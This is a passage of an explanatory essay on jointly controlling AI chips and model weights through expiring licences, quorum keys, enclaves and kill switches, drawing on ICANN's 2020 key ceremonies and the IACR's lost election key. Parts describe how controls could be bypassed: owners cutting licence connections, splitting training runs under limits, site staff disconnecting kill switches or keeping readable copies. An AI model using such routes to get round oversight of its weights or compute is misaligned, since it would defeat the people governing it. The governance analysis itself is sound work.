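The weekly three-of-three chip licence in *d/acc* would do much worse, because a single absence blocks it. If each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time, it would lapse about 14 times a year. Even at 99 per cent, which is reasonable for an institution with staff on call, it would lapse about three times every two years.

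Holders can reduce accidental stops by renewing permission early. If they sign every day but each permission lasts three days, the cluster stops only after they miss three days in a row. By the same arithmetic, that would happen about once in 4,000 years, but a deliberate stop could take up to three days. The arithmetic also assumes that absences on different days are independent, whereas a holder who is in hospital today will probably be there tomorrow.

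### When everyone is away at once

Holders' absences are also often related. Suppose each holder is still reachable 90 per cent of the time, but half of the absences come from events that affect all five at once, such as a failure of their shared network. On 5 per cent of days nobody answers. On other days each holder is reachable about 95 per cent of the time. The chance of missing a quorum rises from 0.86 to 5.1 per cent, so daily renewal would fail about 19 times a year and quarterly renewal about once in five years. Adding more holders would barely help, since the shared event would make them unreachable too.

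ICANN's quorum of three out of seven crypto officers was in doubt within ten years of the first ceremony. On 31 March 2020, Davies reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company rules, and that others had no flights. He was no longer highly confident of reaching the normal quorum. If absences were unrelated and each officer were available 90 per cent of the time, too few would turn up about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years.

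ICANN had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion harder, but this also made them more likely to be absent at the same time, because most of them had to fly. In his June 2020 slides, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020) called dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat. Any arrangement that needs people who live far apart to meet in one room depends on the same airports and borders.

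### Drilling the safe

The first problem that year came before the pandemic. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, one of the two safes stopped opening while staff were replacing its lock. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. Staff couldn't see inside, and at first they had to consider whether someone had forgotten the combination.

A locksmith drilled into the lock for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of its defences. Davies worried, among other things, that the work would not finish before the officers had to fly home, since nobody knew when they could all come back. They stayed extra nights, and the ceremony took place four days late. Davies (2020) writes in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that ICANN had never had to reschedule a ceremony before. ICANN also had a complete replica of the site in Virginia to fall back on.

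The broken lock delayed ICANN's ceremony by four days, but no internet user would have noticed. The ceremony was to produce signatures for April to June, and ICANN had scheduled it 49 days before they were needed. If the officers had been signing a permission needed that same day, the fault would have caused a four-day outage.

The April ceremony had 69 days to spare before 1 July. If ICANN had held no ceremony at all, software that checks signatures would have started rejecting the root zone in July, and lookups would have failed worldwide. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four plans, to try in order:

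- Hold the ceremony in Virginia as normal, with at least three officers.
- Find a date that suited the three officers who lived in the United States, with nobody to spare if one fell ill.
- If neither could happen by 8 May, have staff in Los Angeles run it with no officers in the room.
- If nothing had worked by 19 June, ask the board to suspend signing, and persuade operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

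ICANN went straight to the staff-only plan and held the ceremony in El Segundo on the original date, 23 April. Four officers wrapped the keys to their deposit boxes in opaque material and mailed them in tamper-evident bags, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Four staff members used the keys while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. The group produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, so that nobody would need to travel until about February 2021. ICANN kept the later signatures and released them a quarter at a time.

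When Davies first proposed the idea in March, Myasoedov replied that using the officers' credentials without them "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. He had a point, because staff who also controlled the safes and the building now had the officers' keys. ICANN tried to make up for this with the video link, published footage, and the auditor, who also watched remotely. Outsiders could see that the staff did only what they had announced, but the officers could no longer physically stop them from doing anything else.

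### A lock that nobody can drill

ICANN could bypass its own quorum because the HSM contains the whole key and staff could drill open the officers' boxes, as they had already done for two officers who resigned. A quorum enforced by mathematics can't be bypassed this way.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held an election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the association's rules required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. Two trustees then supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his, so nobody could decrypt the result.

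The IACR cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. It also changed the quorum to two out of three trustees and wrote clearer procedures for them, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as a trustee.

heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as slightly weakening the system's security. Suppose each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key and, separately, a 2 per cent chance of being willing to cheat:

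| Rule | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9 per cent | 1 in 125,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12 per cent | 1 in 845 |

Requiring two of the three trustees instead of all three makes a lost result about 50 times less likely and collusion about 150 times more likely. Readers of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, noticed that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule prevented, and one suggested requiring three out of five. That would tolerate two lost keys and still stop any two dishonest trustees, but it would require finding two more trustees.

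The association lost a month, and its members had to vote again. Custodians who lost the only key to a model's encrypted weights would have to repeat the training run.

### How much slack can a model have?

ICANN can sign months ahead because it knows exactly what it is approving. Custodians of a model don't know this, so although signing ahead would protect users from a missed meeting, it would also leave the custodians unable to withdraw their consent during that time. They could copy ICANN by signing a quarter's weekly licences at once and releasing them one at a time. But whoever stored the unreleased licences could then keep the chips running without the other custodians, unless releasing each licence also took a quorum.

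A training run can tolerate short interruptions fairly well. After a sudden stop, the engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints on 100,000 chips, they lose half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 chip-hours. The idle time wastes far more, at 2.4 million chip-hours for a one-day stop. Even so, a 116-day run that needed new permission from the five holders every day would miss only one renewal on average and finish about a day late. If chips warned the training program before a licence ran out, the program could save a checkpoint and lose almost no work.

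A service with customers can tolerate less interruption. With daily permissions and no overlap, it would be down for about 75 hours a year, and each outage would come without warning to people who rely on it for their work. Switching to an older model that the custodians had already approved for a longer period would reduce the disruption. Recovery also depends on how the chips stop. If they pause, the weights stay in memory and the service can resume at once. If they lose power, each server has to request the decryption key again, which may require the same quorum whose absence caused the stop.

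Custodians can avoid most of this trade-off if they guard the data centre themselves. They can give quarterly permissions, which rarely lapse by accident, and keep a separate emergency switch on site. They can't do this for chips in someone else's building, because the owner could block the order to stop. Those chips need short licences, and their users must accept accidental stops.

### Open or closed

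A lock fails open if it unlocks when something breaks, as a fire exit should, and fails closed if it stays locked, as a bank vault should. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) warned operators before October's key change that the software checking ICANN's signatures fails closed. Suspending the signing in 2020 would have been a deliberate attempt to make the whole system fail open. ICANN expected that this would still cause widespread outages, because it couldn't reach every operator, and thought it might permanently destroy trust in signed DNS.

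Whether a chip fails open or closed, somebody has a reason to cause the failure. If it fails open, its owner can remove the lock by cutting the connection to the licensing body. If it fails closed, anyone who can interrupt the supply of licences can shut it down, whether by attacking the signers' computers, bribing or threatening a blocking group, or starting a war that keeps the signers apart. Petrie's off-switches fail closed. That is the right choice if the main danger is an owner who wants to escape control, but it makes every user of the chips depend on the signers' health, politics and internet connections.

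O'Gara and colleagues also allow an unlicensed chip to be slowed instead of stopped, but this protects users only if the reduced speed is enough for what they need. At 1 per cent of normal speed, a cluster serving a million people could serve 10,000, and somebody would have to decide which people kept access.

### A pause button for the world's chips

The most ambitious use of expiring licences is to stop dangerous training everywhere at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a way to temporarily halt any training above a set amount of computing. It would combine locks on chips with a worldwide register of who has the chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on chip production and exports.

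A national regulator or treaty body would license the chips and could shut them down by refusing renewals. It could refuse one chip because someone had moved it to a banned country, or refuse all of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that an owner could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree to any of this.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a possible starting limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per training run, and a cluster capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second as another trigger for scrutiny. A cluster of that size would reach the limit in 28 hours. If the body decided to pause just after the chips received weekly licences, the cluster could still perform six times as many operations as the limit allows. To stop it short of the limit, licences would have to last about a day. With licences that short,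 a quorum of five people would cause several accidental stops a year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals could be automatic in normal times. That would remove the accidental stops, but a minority that wanted a pause could no longer get one by declining to sign. The chips would still follow a renewal rule, but the people would follow something close to a stop-order rule, because the software would keep issuing licences until enough officials agreed to turn it off.

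The rule also determines who can threaten whom. If governments must renew licences by a two-thirds vote, then in a group of nine any four can refuse to sign until the others give them something unrelated, such as a trade concession. Refusing would shut down their own chips too, which should deter countries that use a lot of them, but a country with few chips would lose little and so have the most reason to make the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests requiring regular signatures from the company that provides the chips. This avoids the problem but gives the power to one company and whichever government can give it orders.

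A time limit would make coercion less rewarding. Any one government could be allowed to stop the chips for 24 hours once a year, with a quorum needed to extend the stop. Without a quorum, nine governments could then stop the chips for at most nine days a year. One day is long enough to call a meeting, though it may be too short to find out whether a model is dangerous.

Pausing everything would also hurt people who have nothing to do with training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data centre cuts off any important non-AI computing in the same building, and recommends keeping AI and non-AI computing apart. Operators could also unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors could confirm this with cameras or, in some cases, from the site's power use. Neither method helps a hospital whose software relies on a model running on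 those chips. To keep that model running, the licences would have to limit traffic between chips instead of clock cycles, or exempt models the governments had already approved.

Nobody knows how much would break in a general stop. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for drills in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. Learning which services have no fallback is worth ten minutes of downtime a year. A five-minute drill wouldn't test whether the signatories could meet to restart everything. ICANN's experience suggests that drills should cover that too, since its staff found the faulty lock only because they happened to be replacing it the day before they needed the safe.

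## What would three institutions control if they shared custody of one model?

Three institutions sharing custody of a model would control when a machine may unlock the weights and which program may use them. They would have much less control over what happens once the weights are unlocked, which depends mostly on who runs the machines. The published proposals for joint custody have not been built, and existing systems provide only part of what joint custody requires.

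### A lease and two blind tests

The lease that the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security demonstrated in 2023 had one custodian and one borrower. As Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains, the custodian sends the borrower a server with an enclave and no model on it. The enclave proves to the custodian's server that it is running the agreed program, and the custodian then sends the model over an encrypted connection. The custodian sets a budget of requests. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that some budget is left, so the model stops answering if the custodian turns that server off.

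The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small network for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays, on an Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) lists slow speed and known attacks on the hardware as obstacles to real use, but describes a scenario in which the United States leases advanced models to its allies in this way. Mithril no longer maintains the underlying software, and Intel is retiring SGX, the type of enclave the demonstration used. The demonstration also had no quorum, because the custodian made every decision alone.

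OpenMined came closer to joint decisions in its 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, where both organisations had to approve and sign the test program before the enclave would run it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the old public model GPT-2 in place of Claude and five rows of a public dataset in place of the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the group needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it, including 71 seconds of machine time. At that pace, they could agree on and run 17 tests in an eight-hour day.

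In 2026 the same software protected real weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the weights stayed with the developer's parent company and only the testers had to worry about the host. The parties also approved only a single test, a much smaller decision than approving general use.

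Governments are still looking for better tools. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks for ways to reduce the risk of weights being copied without authorisation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement on tests that keep models and data confidential.

### Votes on paper

In a response to a US government consultation under President Biden, OpenMined proposed putting a company's model in an enclave and letting a group vote on each use. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* gives an example in which any two of a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee could approve a use. In another version, a set percentage of thousands of voters would have to approve. If any two people out of millions could approve a use, almost nobody would ever be refused, and the model would feel as if the company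 had published it. OpenMined said that the complete system didn't exist yet but might be ready for production in two to three years.

OpenMined also suggests sharing control of only part of a model. Some models look up knowledge in a separate database instead of storing it all in their weights. A developer could publish the model and put the biology section of the database under shared control. The custodians would have less to guard, although a model with good general reasoning might still be dangerous without that section.

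Forethought's plan for a nine-state project lets any six of the nine founders unlock the weights, but deploying a model or releasing its weights needs two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so it can veto either step. It can't veto decryption, because any six of the other eight founders have enough key shares. Those six could therefore deploy the model or release its weights without US consent, even though the treaty forbids it.

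Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's method. Applied directly to a one-terabyte file, that method would give each of the nine founders a one-terabyte share, or nine terabytes in all. It would be far easier to encrypt the weights and split the 32-byte decryption key.

The voting rules come from Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. A split key can't apply this rule by itself, because its threshold doesn't change with time. Someone would have to keep a second set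 of shares with a lower threshold and hand them out on day 60, and everyone else would have to trust them not to do it sooner. An American company, COMSAT, also managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, so the allies had votes but did not run the system.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that are strong in AI but can't keep up with the United States or China alone. It leaves the partnership's founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, and doesn't specify how the members would guard the weights.

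### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model with a terabyte of weights. The developer, its national regulator and a partner research ministry in another country each hold one share of a 2-of-3 decryption key. The machines are in the developer's data centre. Two of the three institutions must sign any change to the list of approved programs and chips. Two must also grant the program a new allowance after every million requests, much like the budget in Mithril's demonstration.

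The arrangement assumes that the developer has deleted every readable copy of the weights left over from training. The other two institutions can't check this, and if a copy remains, the developer can run the model without them.

Any two of the three can act, so no single party has a veto. This is worst for the partner, because the developer and the regulator answer to the same government, which could order both to approve something. The parties could prevent this by giving the partner a piece of the key that the other two always need. In the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, if the key is 7, the partner gets 3, and the developer and the regulator each get 4. Either of them can add 4 to the partner's 3 and recover the key, but together they have only the 4, so they learn nothing about the key. The drawback is that the model then can't start without the partner.

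Under the plain 2-of-3 rule, a server normally restarts and asks for the key, and the regulator's and the partner's systems check the server and send their shares. The regulator and the partner have decided that a certain program may answer a million requests on a certain chip. The hardware keeps the key and the weights away from the server's administrators. The developer's staff control the rest, including which customers get access and whether to start the server.

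At ten requests a second, a million requests last about 28 hours. With many servers, the institutions would soon automate the renewals.

### A second site

The partner now asks to run the model in its own country. Help Net Security notes that customers increasingly want models on infrastructure they control, including clouds in their own countries. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* describes local data centres as insurance against a sudden loss of computing power. It quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, on a country cut off by America: "Are your factories going to still run?"

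Two parties must agree to add the partner's chips to the list, so the developer and the partner could do this over the regulator's objection. The hardware then ensures that only listed chips get the key, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show which building a chip is in. The partner's technicians can now reach machines that hold readable weights, and the other two parties have to trust them not to attack the enclaves. The developer can no longer stop the model by switching off its own servers.

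The partner gets less protection against being cut off than it wanted. Its site still needs key shares from two parties after every restart, so the developer and the regulator could shut it out if both refused. To prevent this, the partner would need the whole key, which would let it run the model without anyone's approval.

### Stopping the model on a Saturday night

Suppose the regulator learns that criminals are using the model to break into hospital computers. It can refuse to renew the allowance, but the other two can renew without it. Even if one of them also refuses, an allowance issued just before the regulator learned of the attacks could last another 28 hours. The hardware enforces only the allowance, but staff at each site can switch off the servers within minutes, so the regulator's fastest option is to phone the developer and the partner and ask them to do that.

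The parties could agree beforehand to let any one of them stop the model. Because the host could block a stop message, the program would have to receive a message from each institution every minute and stop if one didn't arrive. The regulator could then halt both sites by turning off its own server, but a network fault at any of the three institutions would also halt them.

### One party leaves

Next, the partner's country elects a new government, which withdraws from the arrangement. The developer and the regulator can take the partner's chips off the list, refuse new allowances and issue themselves new shares. Until they find a third holder, both must take part in every approval, so either can block the other.

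A partner that withdraws keeps its encrypted copy of the weights and its old key share. That share could still help decrypt the copy if another partner had also kept its old share. If the enclaves work properly, the withdrawing partner's servers stop when their allowance runs out. Until then, the decrypted weights are in chips that the partner owns, in a building that the other two may no longer be able to enter. The partner could also attack the machines before announcing its withdrawal.

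If the developer left instead, the regulator and the partner would still have enough shares to unlock the model. They would have to run it at the partner's site, without the engineers who know how to maintain it, and the developer might still have a readable checkpoint.

### A copy turns up

Finally, a security researcher finds a model on an unknown server that gives the same answers as the shared one. The three institutions can vote to shut down their own service, but neither that vote nor their hardware affects the copy.

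The three institutions can still try to trace a stolen copy through door logs, camera footage and interviews at each site. Tracing would be easier if they had trained different secret questions and answers into each site's copy, as Sentient's researchers did with the models they distributed. If the stolen copy gave the answers assigned to one site, it probably came from there. If it gave none of them, the thief might have trained them out or taken an old checkpoint from the developer. Two holders could also have combined their shares on a laptop, which neither site's records would show.

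### Whose building?

Most of these outcomes would change if the machines were somewhere else.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it within minutes | Who can physically reach the weights in use | What two of the three parties can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | Developer's staff | Developer's staff | Make the developer run it |
| Partner's data centre | Partner's staff | Partner's staff | Make the partner switch it off before its allowance ends |
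| Neutral host | Host's staff | Host's staff | Overrule the host or its government |
| Split across three sites | Any of the three | Each party, for its own third | Run it without the third party |

A neutral host has less reason to steal the weights than a competitor or a foreign ministry, but the host's government could order it to shut down or let agents in. Trask and colleagues argue that their method requires no trust in the cloud provider, because the hardware and attestation services verify the enclave. Physical attacks on enclaves weaken that argument. Abecassis and colleagues are more cautious and want a multinational project to rely as little as possible on computers in non-member states, whose owners could tamper with the model or cut off access, though they accept that better hardware security might change this. The three parties could also guard the neutral site together.

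Forethought wants half of its project's computing power in the United States. The other founders would have kill switches there, but the people in the building could disconnect them. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter describes a variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them. If the United States owned the half located there, the other eight founders could destroy the other half. The Americans could still finish a four-month training run on the remaining chips in about eight months.

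*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists splitting the model, so that each party holds a different part of the weights, as one route to shared control. Each of the three sites could run a third of the layers. If a message took 20 milliseconds to travel between sites, each token would spend 60 milliseconds in transit, which would limit a conversation to about 16 tokens a second. That is fast enough to read comfortably, but every party would have to be online all the time.

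Restoring the 2-of-3 rule would require storing each third of the model at two sites. The developer could hold parts A and B, the regulator B and C, and the partner C and A. Any two institutions would then have the whole model, but each institution would also have two-thirds of it in readable form.

### Is it worth doing?

The best argument for joint custody is that it makes acting alone harder and easier to notice. In an ordinary company, a few administrators could start a private copy of a model without anyone outside knowing. With a 2-of-3 key, an institution would have to persuade another one, which creates a witness, or attack the hardware, which takes equipment and time. The regulator and the partner can also read the program before it runs, and a shared log like the one in OpenMined's 2024 trial would let each see what the others had approved. A company under pressure to hand over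 its weights could truthfully say that it couldn't unlock them alone.

The best argument against shared custody is that it can make people think a model is under control when it isn't. OpenMined admits that when a company shares the vote with only one other party, the result is "still fundamentally a closed-source AI". Adding a third party helps only if that party is willing to refuse. The public may hear that a regulator holds a key and assume that it supervises how people use the model, when it has only approved a program and a list of chips. If the model caused harm, the developer could point to the regulator's signature. Legislators might also see less need for inspectors. Forethought itself worries that involving more actors could make the weights harder to secure.

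In this invented case, the objections to joint custody are stronger than the arguments for it. The developer hosts the machines and once had readable weights, so the regulator can observe the program well but can't stop the model alone. Joint custody would be much more useful if the training program had encrypted every checkpoint from the start, the three parties guarded the building together, and any one of them could halt the model. The parties would then have to pay for the guards and accept more accidental stops.
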